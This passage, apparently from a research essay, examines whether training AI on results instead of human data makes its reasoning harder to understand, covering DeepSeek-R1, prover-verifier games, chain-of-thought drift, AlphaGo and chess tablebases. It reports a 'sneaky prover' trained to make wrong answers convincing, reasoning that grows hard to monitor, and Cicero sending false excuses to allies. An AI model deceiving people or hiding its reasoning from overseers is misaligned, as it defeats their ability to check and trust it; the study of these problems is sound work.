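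DeepSeek also used a KL penalty, which can limit this kind of change, but gave it a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. The penalty could slow the change between replacements, but it did not hold the finished model to the base model's writing style.

### How DeepSeek made the reasoning readable

The company then brought people back into the process to build DeepSeek-R1. Researchers collected R1-Zero solutions that were correct and reasonably readable, and human annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote other solutions using these as examples, and people checked the results. The company trained the base model on thousands of the rewritten solutions before starting reinforcement learning.

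The researchers also added a reward for using the right language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

In the example with 4 correct answers out of 16, suppose half the words in two of the correct answers are in the wrong language. Those two answers get a language reward of 0.5, and all the others get 1. The advantage is then about +2.3 for a correct answer in the right language, +0.9 for a correct mixed one and −0.5 for a wrong one, so the model can learn to prefer readable solutions among the correct ones. But the balance is crude, because a correct answer entirely in the wrong language gets the same total reward as a wrong answer entirely in the right one.

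Guo and colleagues tested the language reward by training a model with 7 billion parameters, far smaller than R1, with and without it. Without the reward, the model kept to one language less and less as training continued, while with it the model's use of language stayed stable. Accuracy in mathematics was about the same either way, and accuracy in coding was slightly lower with the reward. But the reward is based only on counting words, so a chain of thought can be entirely in English and still make no sense.

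The scores of the full-sized models differ more. The table shows R1-Zero and three stages in the development of R1. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad for high school students, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after the rewritten examples | R1 after reinforcement learning with the language reward | Finished R1 |
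|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |

The low mathematics scores after training on the rewritten examples are not surprising, since that version had not yet gone through any reinforcement learning. The finished R1 is better than R1-Zero at coding and slightly better on AIME, but R1-Zero is 9 points ahead on CNMO and 4 points ahead on GPQA Diamond. Readability may not explain these gaps, because R1 was also trained on about 800,000 further examples, including writing and translation, and with rewards for helpfulness and safety.

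R1's AIME score is also some evidence against the idea that human examples cap performance, because R1 started from examples in a human style and still did at least as well as R1-Zero. However, the rewriting mainly changed the style of R1-Zero's solutions, so the result does not show what happens when a model learns the content of human reasoning.

R1 often writes "I" in its reasoning, whereas R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek wanted the first-person style because users find it more intuitive and engaging. The researchers warn that it may also lead to "unwarranted trust", and say that the vivid style mostly reflects their own design choices. R1's conversational tone is therefore not evidence that its reasoning is faithful.

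### An experiment with human checkers

DeepSeek did not test how well people could check R1-Zero's reasoning, but an earlier OpenAI experiment tested this for another model. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) started with a model from the GPT-4 family that had learned from varied mathematical text, including human-written proofs. They trained it on primary-school word problems, with a reward that depended only on the final answer.

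Accuracy rose, but the solutions became longer as the model began to solve each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. A small KL penalty during training did not prevent this.

The researchers then recruited 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct, giving them 45 seconds for each one. The solutions came from the starting model, two later points in the correctness-only training, and a model trained by a different method. Each person saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions and worked for at most four hours, to limit learning and fatigue. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements.

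OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people checking a model's solutions became slower and less accurate as the model was trained longer on correctness alone. They made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily trained model's solutions as on less trained ones. The decline was largest for problems the model could not reliably solve, where a human check would be most useful.

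This is stronger evidence than the reports about R1-Zero, because the same kind of people judged solutions from different stages of the same training. But the time limit probably accounts for part of the effect, because a solution that is twice as long is harder to check in 45 seconds, however clear it is. With unlimited time, people might have done better on the long solutions, but probably not on the unintelligible ones.

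### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Kirchner and colleagues also tested a way to prevent the decline, based on a game between two models. The prover writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely they are to be correct. A prompt assigns the prover one of two roles. The helpful prover tries to convince the verifier with correct solutions, and the sneaky prover tries to convince it with incorrect ones.

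Training proceeds in rounds. In each round, the researchers first train a new verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. They then train the prover against it. Let V′ be a solution's score from the verifier minus the average score for that batch of solutions. The prover's reward is:

- −1 if V′ is zero or negative
- V′ if V′ is positive and the solution suits the role (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one)
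- −V′ if V′ is positive and the solution does not suit the role

For example, if the helpful prover writes a correct solution that scores 0.8 above the average, its reward is 0.8. An incorrect solution with the same score would get −0.8. A correct solution that scored below the average would get −1, so the helpful prover has to be convincing as well as correct.

The next verifier trains on the sneaky prover's solutions from earlier rounds, so old tricks stop working and the sneaky prover has to find subtler ones. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover set the problem up correctly but wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. In the third round, it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 and her father's as 5 × 15, or 75. Each multiplication is right, but Shawna's age should have been 3 × 3.

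By the end, people could check the helpful prover's solutions just as well as the starting model's, and the helpful prover was much more accurate. But its accuracy improved only about half as much as that of a model rewarded for correctness alone, according to OpenAI. The researchers call this loss a "legibility tax".

People's accuracy at checking the sneaky prover's solutions fell over the rounds, which suggests that the mistakes became harder for people to spot too. This result is less reliable because it comes from a pilot study with only ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month and may have improved with practice or grown tired. The researchers describe the study as potentially flawed.

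The method also depended on the size of the verifier. It worked when the verifier was pre-trained with about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. When the two models were the same size, the prover was accurate but its solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very weak verifier may be unable to check solutions at all, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They do not rule out poorly chosen training settings as a cause of these failures.

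No person rated the solutions for clarity during this training. The pressure to write clearly came from a small model that had learned to judge correctness from an answer key, yet the solutions also became clearer to people. However, the researchers used only one set of fairly easy problems. Their method also needs an answer key, so it does not solve the problem of checking answers when nobody knows the correct one.

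### Separating solving from explaining

The helpful prover had to work out the answer and convince the verifier in the same piece of writing, which Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge may have exaggerated the legibility tax. A model might instead solve a problem in messy notes and then write a clean solution, as a student can.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tests this idea with two models. A solver trains only to get correct answers. A translator then rewrites each solution so that a smaller verifier can check it. A "sneaky" version of the translator is trained to make wrong answers convincing, which forces the verifier to improve.

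On 1,024 primary-school problems, the solver got 57.0% right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. A model trained in the ordinary prover-verifier game got only 22.3% right. Separating the two jobs therefore appears to remove almost all the loss of accuracy, but Kim and Lee point out that their version of the ordinary game did not let the model reason before it wrote its solution, which may have been a main cause of its low score. They also used fairly weak models; the base model solved only 9.6% of the problems.

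They did not test the translations on people, which is the larger gap in the evidence. They observed that the solutions became shorter and more structured as training continued. This would probably help a reader, but a short solution may also leave out a necessary step.

They call the translator "faithful" if its solution ends with the same answer as the solver's, which it did in 99.8% of test problems. This is much weaker than the usual meaning of faithfulness, because the translator could ignore the solver's reasoning and write a standard textbook derivation that reaches the same answer. This may not matter for a word problem, where the reader mainly wants to know whether the answer is right. It would matter if the reader wanted to know why a model had chosen a course of action, since a persuasive explanation could hide the actual reason.

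DeepSeek used a similar two-step process to prepare R1's training examples. It had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite R1-Zero's reasoning as a clear solution and told it not to add any steps or conclusions. This instruction is stricter than only requiring the final answer to match, but DeepSeek-V3 may not have always followed it.

### Evidence from other models

Unreadable reasoning has also appeared in more recent models. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives an example from an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models. GPT-5's reasoning includes the fragments "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" shortly before the model moves on to its "final code steps". OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of a later model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor, but the cause remains unclear.

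Sullivan and Koller also summarise a study by Jose (2025), which found passages of apparent nonsense in the otherwise valid reasoning of several leading models. Removing these passages made the models considerably less accurate, which suggests that text people cannot read can still help a model reach the right answer. However, the accuracy could also have fallen because deleting text gave the models an unfamiliar input, so the result does not prove that the nonsense had a hidden meaning.

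A much larger comparison used weak language models as the readers. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 openly available models answering questions in mathematics, science and logic. They gave two small models progressively longer opening portions of each chain and asked them to finish the problem. A chain scored highly if the small models often reached the right answer.

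The researchers found that more accurate models tended to produce less helpful chains of thought. The correlation was −0.39, on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none, and it barely changed when they adjusted for length. The table shows six of the 12 models.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for helping weaker models (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
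| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 |

The exceptions are large. Kimi-K2-Thinking was the third most accurate model and the most helpful to weak readers, while Magistral-Small was in the middle for accuracy and last for helpfulness. Counting each of the 12 models once, the correlation between the overall accuracy and helpfulness rankings is only about −0.17, which could easily be chance. So these results do not show that a more capable model must be harder to follow.

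They also do not isolate the effect of the reward. The 12 models come from different companies and differ in size, data and training, and some learned partly by imitating other models. DeepSeek-R1, which came third, had benefited from the rewritten examples and the language reward. The models did not include R1-Zero, which would have been an informative comparison with R1.

It is also uncertain whether a chain of thought that helps a small model would help a person. The OpenAI experiment suggests it might, because solutions that a small verifier could check were easier for people to check too. But a person may prefer a short explanation, and short chains did not always help the small models. Gemma-3-12B wrote about 690 tokens per problem and ranked seventh, while OpenReasoning-32B wrote about 5,700 and ranked second.

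Roytburg and colleagues left out the leading commercial models because their makers release only summaries of the reasoning. Users of those models might see a clear summary without knowing whether the full reasoning is clear or whether the summary leaves out something important.

### Does better reasoning have to be less readable?

Sullivan and Koller try to prove that there is an unavoidable conflict between rewards and human language. They define a model's language drift as its average distance from human writing, measured with KL divergence:

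drift = average over prompts of the sum of P × ln(P/π)

P is the probability that people would write a particular chain of thought and answer, π is the probability that the model would, and the sum covers everything that either could write.

They prove that drift has no upper limit when the reward depends only on the answer. The model's expected reward is the total probability of reaching the right answer by any chain of thought. If the model moves probability from a readable chain to an unreadable one that leads to the same answer, the reward does not change. Supervised learning penalizes the model whenever it assigns a low probability to its training examples, so drift has a fixed limit. This limit depends on the examples, which may be hard to read.

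However, writing with a high drift score can still be readable. Suppose people use two equally clear phrasings half the time each, and a model uses the first 99.99% of the time. The drift is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9999) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.0001), or about 3.9. As the model's use of the second phrasing approaches zero, drift grows without limit, yet every sentence remains clear. The proof therefore shows that a reward for correct answers allows unreadable reasoning, as the advantage formula already suggested, but it does not show that the reward produces any.

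Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the highest reward a model can reach. They take this to suggest that developers cannot make reasoning easier to monitor without making the most advanced models less capable. The proof does not establish this. The best possible policy always gives the most probable correct answer, while people sometimes give other answers, so a model can drift by changing only its answers. The researchers acknowledge that its reasoning need not change.

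They argue that on problems people cannot solve, correct answers would still require a change in language. Human reasoning on such problems mostly leads to wrong answers, so if a model wrote the same reasoning and then gave the right answer, its words must have changed meaning. But a model could instead find a new argument and write it in ordinary English. This would count as drift because people rarely write that argument, but mathematicians could still read it.

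The researchers also acknowledge that their proofs do not show how much drift a model needs in practice. A very small drift might earn almost all of the possible reward. DeepSeek's test of the language reward is consistent with this, since accuracy stayed about the same in mathematics and was only slightly lower in coding.

In their experiments, language drifted more under reinforcement learning than under supervised learning when the base model could not already produce the reasoning a task needed. Reinforcement learning might only have to make readable solutions more common if the base model can already write them, but a model that has to discover a new method might also develop a new way of writing. Readable reasoning would then be hardest to keep on the problems where people most need help.

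One small model in the study wrote about the cost of a dog when the problem was about the cost of grooming it, so a person could read every word and still misunderstand the reasoning. Sullivan and Koller also found that training runs with the same starting model and problems developed different ways of writing, much as separate copies of AlphaZero came to prefer different openings. A person who learned to read one model's reasoning might therefore have to start again with the next, and another AI model might not be able to read that reasoning either.

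## Is the loss of understandability caused by removing human data?

Some of AlphaZero's plans and much of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's writing are hard to follow. Both systems learned mainly from whether they succeeded, but this doesn't show that the lack of human examples made them hard to follow. Developers who remove human examples usually replace them with a reward for results, and the new system is often larger or stronger than the old one. Any of these changes could make a system harder to understand.

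Understandability could be lost in several ways. A reward for results may be the same whether or not people can explain the strategy. The system may form concepts that people have no words for. Or the correct way to play may have no short explanation, whatever data the system is trained on.

### Equally good strategies

Suppose a game has 1,000 strategies that win equally often, and people can explain 10 of them. A reward for winning gives all 1,000 the same score, so training that picked one at random would have a 1% chance of picking an explainable one. A program that copied human players would probably have a higher chance, because players tend to pass on strategies that somebody can teach.

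AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol is a real example of this indifference. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, regardless of the margin. It would choose a line with a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over one with an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. Late in the second game, its move 167 looked to commentators like an obvious mistake that gave Lee a chance. An Younggil, a professional player, suggested that such slack-looking moves might be better seen as a declaration of victory. Go players normally judge a move partly by the points it gains, which AlphaGo's reward did not count. AlphaGo had learned from human games, so a lack of human data cannot explain the commentators' confusion.

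In practice, training changes a network in small steps, so the network tends to reach strategies whose early, partial versions already help it win, rather than landing on a strategy at random. Networks also tend to fit simple patterns before complicated ones. For example, AlphaZero learned the value of the pieces before king safety, as a human beginner might.

If these tendencies make each explainable strategy 50 times as likely as each of the others, the chance of getting an explainable one is (10 × 50)/(10 × 50 + 990), or about 34%. If they make each explainable strategy half as likely as each of the others, the chance is 5/(5 + 990), or 0.5%. The number of strategies matters less than which ones training makes more likely. The simplest strategy for a network may not be the simplest for a person. In Go, for example, ladders are easy for beginners, but AlphaGo Zero learned them late.

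If the 10 explainable strategies win as often as the rest, the problem is easy to fix, because a small extra reward for explainability would lead the system to one of them without losing any games. The fix would lose games only if the explainable strategies were weaker, and in that case rewarding only wins would push the system towards strategies that people can't explain.

### Concepts without names

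An idea can lack a name because nobody has thought of it yet. Dharna and colleagues describe two experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. In the first, agents that trained independently kept betraying each other. In the second, agents trained with a method called LOLA, which takes into account how an agent's actions will change what its opponent learns. They learned tit-for-tat, the well-known strategy of cooperating first and betraying only an opponent who has betrayed you.

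In a follow-up experiment, agents trained with a method called M-FOS found a form of extortion that game theorists had identified only a few years earlier. Dharna and colleagues point out that with slightly different timing, this would have counted as a machine's discovery. The strategy would then have had no name, but it would have been just as easy to explain once a theorist had worked it out.

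Systems trained on human examples can also develop unfamiliar strategies. In 2022, Meta built a program called Diplodocus to play Gunboat Diplomacy, a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players control European powers and may not talk to each other. Its training relied heavily on human play, but it often made moves that experienced players avoid. It built fleets as Germany, which is traditionally a land power. In one game as England, it abandoned its whole homeland, later recaptured it and finished in a very strong position.

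Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on a related Meta program, could explain the German strategy in a few sentences. The fleets are nearly useless for defence, so the plan depends on France not attacking. Most people playing France did not attack, because they saw no threat in a Germany made up of fleets. Zijlstra has adopted some of the program's ideas, but although he understands its full German opening, he won't play it because he finds the commitment too risky.

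Dharna and colleagues attribute this kind of strangeness to the reward. Reinforcement learning maximises the average result, while people often give more weight to the worst case. For example, a strategy that scores 10 points half the time and nothing otherwise averages 5, so it ranks higher under reinforcement learning than one that always scores 4. Many people would prefer the certain 4. A system given human examples can therefore still surprise people, even when it uses only concepts they have.

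Researchers would need to show that systems trained without human examples form more unfamiliar concepts than systems trained with them before blaming those concepts on missing human data. Schut and colleagues' comparison of AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games hints at this, but they made it using a network trained only on AlphaZero's games.

### Perfect play without a short explanation

A chess endgame tablebase lists every possible position for a given small set of pieces, with the result of perfect play from each. A computer works out the entries backwards from the rules, using no human games and no learning.

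The computer first finds every position in which the defender is checkmated. It then finds the positions from which the attacker can reach one of these in a single move, then the positions in which every move by the defender leads to one of those, and so on. If D is the distance from a won position to checkmate, counting each player's move separately, then:

- D = 0 if the defender is checkmated
- D = 1 + the smallest D that a move can reach, if the attacker is to move
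- D = 1 + the largest D that a move can reach, if the defender is to move

If the attacker has three moves, leading to positions 8, 14 and 20 steps from checkmate, the first move is best, so D, the current position's distance from checkmate, is 9. When the computer can't add any more positions, the remaining ones are not wins for the attacker. Some tablebases measure the distance to a decisive capture rather than to checkmate.

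Tablebases corrected some human beliefs. In 1851, Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling claimed that a knight could hold out against two bishops by setting up a fortress. Tablebases later showed that the bishops generally win, although it can take 66 moves to capture the knight or give checkmate. A program that learned from older chess books might have picked up the mistake. Tablebases and programs that learn only by self-play don't have this imitation bias, but self-play programs can still make mistakes of their own, unlike tablebases.

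But tablebases are perfect only for the rules their programmers supply. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Some tablebases ignore this rule, so some of the wins they list would be draws in a real game.

Chess players soon found that they could not follow the tables' moves. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories computed a table of about four million entries for king and queen against king and rook, an ending that players had regarded as a fairly straightforward win for the queen. Donald Michie, an AI researcher in Edinburgh, saw the table presented at a 1977 conference in Toronto. His *Human Window on the World* (1985) describes Thompson's method as the ultimate in "hammer and tongs".

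Two International Masters at the conference, former world correspondence champion Hans Berliner and Canadian champion Lawrence Day, tried to win with the queen while the table controlled the rook. They failed despite many attempts, according to Michie's 1977 account, which van Emden and Vellino quote at length in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*. The two players wanted to know the main ideas behind the defence, but they could not get them from Thompson or from the program, which in Michie's words had "no conceptual interface".

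In 1978, the grandmaster Walter Browne took up the same challenge. He started from a position in which perfect play would win the rook or give checkmate in 31 moves. After 45 moves, he realised he would not manage it within 50. He studied the ending, played again later that month from a different position, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

Larger tables produced much stranger play. In 1991, Lewis Stiller found a win that takes 262 moves in an ending with six pieces. The chess writer Tim Krabbé wrote that a grandmaster understands such moves no better than someone who learned chess the day before.

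These tables used no human data, but using it would not have made perfect play easier to explain. Any other method of computing perfect play would produce equally good moves that are just as hard to explain. A program trained on human games could have been easier to follow in these endings only if it played them worse.

### Is there really no short explanation?

A counting argument suggests that short explanations should be rare. Suppose each of four million positions offered only two moves. There would be 2^4,000,000 possible tables listing one move for each position. There are fewer than 2^1,001 descriptions of at most 1,000 bits, so almost every possible table has no description that short, or even close to that short.

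Unlike a typical table, Thompson's has a short description. The rules of chess and the instruction to work backwards from checkmate fit in a small program, and together they determine the value of every position. But a player at the board can't use this description, because nobody can work through millions of positions by hand.

A useful explanation has to be short enough to remember and quick enough to apply, but it doesn't have to reproduce every move in the table. From the hardest winning positions, the player with the queen needs 31 moves to win the rook or give checkmate. The fifty-move rule allows 50, so that player can waste up to 19 moves and still win.

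John Nunn, a grandmaster who has written several books based on tablebases, used this kind of slack. He divides the defence into four stages and recommends a method for breaking each one. Some of the moves are slower than the tablebase's but easier to remember. He says that knowing how to solve two positions is enough for the third stage. The method is still difficult. In 2006, Alexander Morozevich failed to win this ending against Dmitry Jakovenko because a careless king move allowed a stalemate after about 40 moves.

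The queen-against-rook ending therefore has a teachable explanation for good play, though perhaps not for perfect play. No comparable method is known for Stiller's longest wins. It is an open question whether superhuman Go or chess is more like the queen-against-rook ending or Stiller's wins, and the answer probably varies by position.

### Michie's human window

Michie thought that builders should aim for programs people can follow, and he used chess endgames to study how. Van Emden and Vellino explain his idea by comparing four programs that all play the queen's side perfectly:

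1. A table that gives a move for every position
2. A search that works out every line to the end of the game
3. Rules that match each class of positions with a move
4. Rules that match each class of positions with a goal, followed by a short search for a way to reach it

A person could look up an answer in the table, but the table gives no reasons for it. A person can understand the full search's instructions and check that they are correct, but cannot carry them out. The third and fourth programs avoid both problems if their classes and goals make sense to people. For example, a player can both understand and follow the instruction "drive the king to the edge of the board." Michie used the term "human window" for the region where a program is both intelligible to people and possible for them to carry out.

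Van Emden and Vellino argue that limited computing resources should push programs towards the window. The table needs the most memory and the full search needs the most processing. Dividing the game into stages greatly reduces the processing. With ten possible moves at every turn, a search 12 turns deep considers 10¹² lines, while three searches of 4 turns each consider only 30,000 in total. If memory and processing both cost money, the cheapest program will usually use some of each, and van Emden and Vellino expect it to contain something like concepts.

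Their argument is stronger for chess as a whole than for four-piece endings, whose tables now fit on any computer. A table for all of chess would need around 10⁵⁰ entries, so any strong program has to compress its knowledge. But compression doesn't guarantee human concepts. AlphaZero combines a compact network with a limited search, so it falls between the two extremes, and researchers still can't explain much of what its later layers do. Van Emden and Vellino leave neural networks out of their comparison because they see no clear way to measure them on the same scale.

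Michie also wanted machines to pass on their knowledge. *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (Michie, 1982) treats intelligibility to the user as a goal of machine learning, in addition to information that is more accurate, more plentiful or cheaper to obtain. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) reports on a project to represent human concepts in machines, partly by automating the development of concepts from examples.

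In another paper from 1988, *Machine Learning in the Next Five Years*, Michie set out three standards. A program meets the weak standard if examples improve its performance, and the strong one if it can also state what it has learned in explicit symbols. To meet the "ultra-strong" standard, it must teach people well enough that they perform better than they would after studying the examples alone. This standard is stricter than the test in the AlphaZero study, which showed four grandmasters only examples and had no comparison group.

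Michie's standards don't depend on where the examples came from. A system could meet or fail the highest standard whether it learned entirely from self-play or from people.

A system can be hard to understand even if it uses no machine learning. In the 1970s, the Dutch steel company Hoogovens used a computer to control a mill that rolled hot steel into thin sheets. The company had accurate mathematical models of the process, and kept human operators to step in if the computer seemed about to fail. According to van Emden and Vellino, the operators could not make sense of what the mill was doing. They were tempted to intervene when the computer was working well, and once they had learned to stand back, they failed to intervene when they should have.

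Michie blamed the loss of understandability on programs written only for performance. People designed the Hoogovens system from models that engineers understood, but the human knowledge in its design did not make its behaviour clear to the operators.

### Strength and size as rival causes

AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, a famous example of an AI move that people did not understand at the time, came from a system first trained on human games. AlphaGo learned to predict about 30 million moves from 160,000 games by strong players on the KGS server, then improved through self-play.

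Even the people who built AlphaGo were confused. Marc Lanctot, who helped develop it, watched the game with colleagues in DeepMind's London office. He told Dharna and colleagues that Lucas Baker, who was explaining the moves to the room, paused at this move and said he would not expect it in a human game. The group spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be.

Silver said after the game that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000. The part of the system that had learned from people therefore weighed strongly against the move, but the search and the estimate of who would win outweighed it. Human examples at the start of training did not prevent the surprise, but they may still have made a difference, since a version trained without them might have produced more such moves.

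It is also hard to understand how systems that only copy people work internally. A base language model receives no reward for results, yet Gupta and colleagues had to run detailed experiments to trace a single habit, giving in to a wrong suggestion, to a few parts of the network. Neural networks are hard to understand because they store what they learn in huge quantities of numbers that have no individual meaning. This difficulty should grow with the size of the network, wherever the data came from.

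Human data can also make a system's messages easy to read while giving it convincing ways to mislead. Meta's Cicero played the full version of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in ordinary language. Zijlstra explains that it drafted messages that were honest about its plans, and a filter then removed those that would put it at a disadvantage. If it was about to betray a player, it often sent nothing. When it had ignored an ally's proposal, it might apologise in the next round and claim that it had not seen the message in time. Zijlstra presumes that it learned this excuse from human players, who often use it after a silence.

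The table compares several of these systems.

| System | Learned from human examples? | Optimised for results? | What people could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen-against-rook table | No | Yes | How the table was made, but not its defence |
| LOLA agents | No | Yes | The strategy, which was tit-for-tat |
| AlphaGo | Yes | Yes | Move 37, but only in hindsight |
| Diplodocus | Yes | Yes | Its strategies, once an expert had studied them |
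| Base language model | Yes | No | Its text, but little of the computation behind it |

The first two systems used no human examples, yet the one for the chess ending was baffling and the one for the prisoner's dilemma was entirely familiar. The difference lies mainly in the task, since the prisoner's dilemma gives each player only two choices and the chess ending has millions of positions. Strength can't be the whole cause either, because a child can learn the strategy of a perfect noughts and crosses player. Strength probably makes a system hard to follow when the task is complicated enough that people still have a lot to discover about it.

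### A comparison that would separate the causes

To isolate the effect of human data, researchers would need two systems with the same architecture and equal strength, only one of which had learned from people. DeepMind had most of what this comparison requires in 2017. AlphaGo Zero became stronger than AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games, so AlphaGo Zero must have been about as strong as Master at some point in its training. Researchers could compare Master with a version of AlphaGo Zero saved at that point, after removing Master's hand-made features and rollouts so that only the data differed.

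They could then ask professionals to study each program and predict its moves in new positions, including familiar positions with one important stone moved. Probes could measure how well each network represented human concepts. If the self-taught version was harder to predict and represented human concepts less well, human data would be making a difference. If the two versions did equally well on both tests, strength or size would be the more likely cause. The researchers would need to train each version several times, because separate runs can produce programs with different preferences.

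In the closest published comparison, Silver and colleagues trained two versions of the same network, one on human games and one through self-play. The self-play version matched professionals' moves only about five percentage points less often than the human-trained one. But the two versions were not equally strong, and the test measured how closely they resembled professionals, not how well professionals could understand them.

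Reasoning models would need a similar experiment, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1 share a base model but differ in their examples, rewards and amount of training.

### Why strong systems might stay understandable

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve. If this is right, a network that learns from experience could end up with many of the same concepts as one that learns from human data, because both would be representing the same world.

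They compared networks by looking at which items each one treats as similar. For a given picture, they found its nearest neighbours in each of two networks, then calculated the share that the two lists had in common. If each list has ten neighbours and three appear in both, the score is 0.3. They found that better language models tended to agree more with vision models, even though one kind had learned from text and the other from images.

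The highest of these scores was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the gap is noise or a real difference. Some other measures of similarity rise because networks get larger, which makes comparisons across sizes unreliable. The biggest problem here is that people took the pictures and wrote the text, so the networks may agree because they share human data. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about a system that has none. The researchers also accept that a system built for one narrow task may not converge with the others.

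Games provide some evidence without this problem. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Silver says that AlphaGo Zero discovered all the joseki that people play and then discarded some of them. His claim goes beyond the published paper, which documents five common joseki. It suggests that self-taught systems rediscover human ideas on the way to other ones, but don't necessarily keep them.

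In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes the common belief that accurate models have to be complicated. One of her examples is a short list of rules that predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system used in American courts.

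In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022), Semenova, Rudin and Parr explain why this might happen often. If a large share of possible models are almost as accurate as the best one, at least one of them is likely to be simple. For example, if 2% of possible models are that accurate, and a set of 1,000 simple models is roughly representative of all possible models, about 20 of the simple ones should be that accurate too.

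As in the earlier example of 1,000 strategies, when many strategies are equally good, training may settle on one that nobody can explain. But having many also makes it more likely that an explainable one exists. Developers would have to look for it, since a reward for results alone doesn't favor explainable strategies.

It is unclear how far Rudin's argument applies to the systems discussed here. Her strongest examples use data with a few meaningful categories, such as age and number of offences, while a Go program starts with the positions of stones. Semenova and colleagues later argued that noisy data makes simple models more competitive, because complicated models can't gain much from details that are partly random. The rules of chess and Go have no randomness, and an exact calculation many moves ahead can decide a game, so simple models may perform worse there because they leave out details.

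Chris Olah, one of the founders of research into the inner workings of neural networks, has suggested that understandability both falls and rises as models improve. *Chris Olah's Views on AGI Safety* (2019), by AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, describes his view that very simple models are easy to understand. As models improve, they become harder to understand because their concepts are confused, then easier again as they form clear concepts like those people use. Beyond human level, Olah expects the concepts to become increasingly alien.

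Olah's suggestion was a conjecture, and the curve that accompanied it was not based on measurements. One result from AlphaZero fits the conjecture. The network's representation of threats became more like the human-written formula and then less like it, but other human concepts did not follow this pattern. The conjecture also concerns how capable a system is, regardless of where its data comes from. If Olah is right, human examples might delay the loss of understandability by keeping a system close to human level, but a system well beyond that level would become hard to understand whether or not it learned from human data.

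### Detectors designed by a computer

The same question arises in physics, where computer search has produced designs that experts struggled to understand. Dharna and colleagues mention quantum optics experiments that researchers at first dismissed as impossible and later confirmed.

Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari describe a larger project in *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025). A gravitational-wave detector splits a laser beam, sends it down long arms and recombines it to measure tiny changes in distance. Krenn and colleagues gave a program a flexible layout of lasers, mirrors and other parts. A simulator calculated how sensitive each design would be, and the program repeatedly adjusted the parts to improve its sensitivity. The team published 50 designs that outperformed a planned next-generation detector in simulation, at least for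 the kinds of signal they were meant to detect.

The program did not copy existing detectors, although people chose the available parts, wrote the simulator and decided what to measure. Its designs were difficult to follow even though it had no trained neural network, whose workings might be hard to read. Adhikari told *Quanta Magazine* in 2025 that the early designs looked alien and had no sense of symmetry. The program was rewarded only for sensitivity, so nothing pushed it toward a tidy layout, and the researchers had to simplify the designs before they could study them.

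It took months to understand one of the designs, which added a three-kilometre ring that the light travelled around before reaching the sensor. The ring turned out to use an idea for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

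## What does adding some human data back gain, and what does it cost?

AlphaGo Zero beat the best program that had started from human games, so human data may have made Go programs somewhat weaker. When a system has to work with people, human data can make it stronger and more human-like, meaning that it more often does what a person would do in the same situation. A human-like system isn't necessarily predictable, and people can learn to predict a machine that behaves strangely but consistently. A human-like system also isn't necessarily explainable, because people can't always explain their own actions.

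### Why cooperation is different

Go and chess are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player gains exactly what the other loses. In such games, self-play is meant to find a strategy that works against every opponent, although KataGo did not find one.

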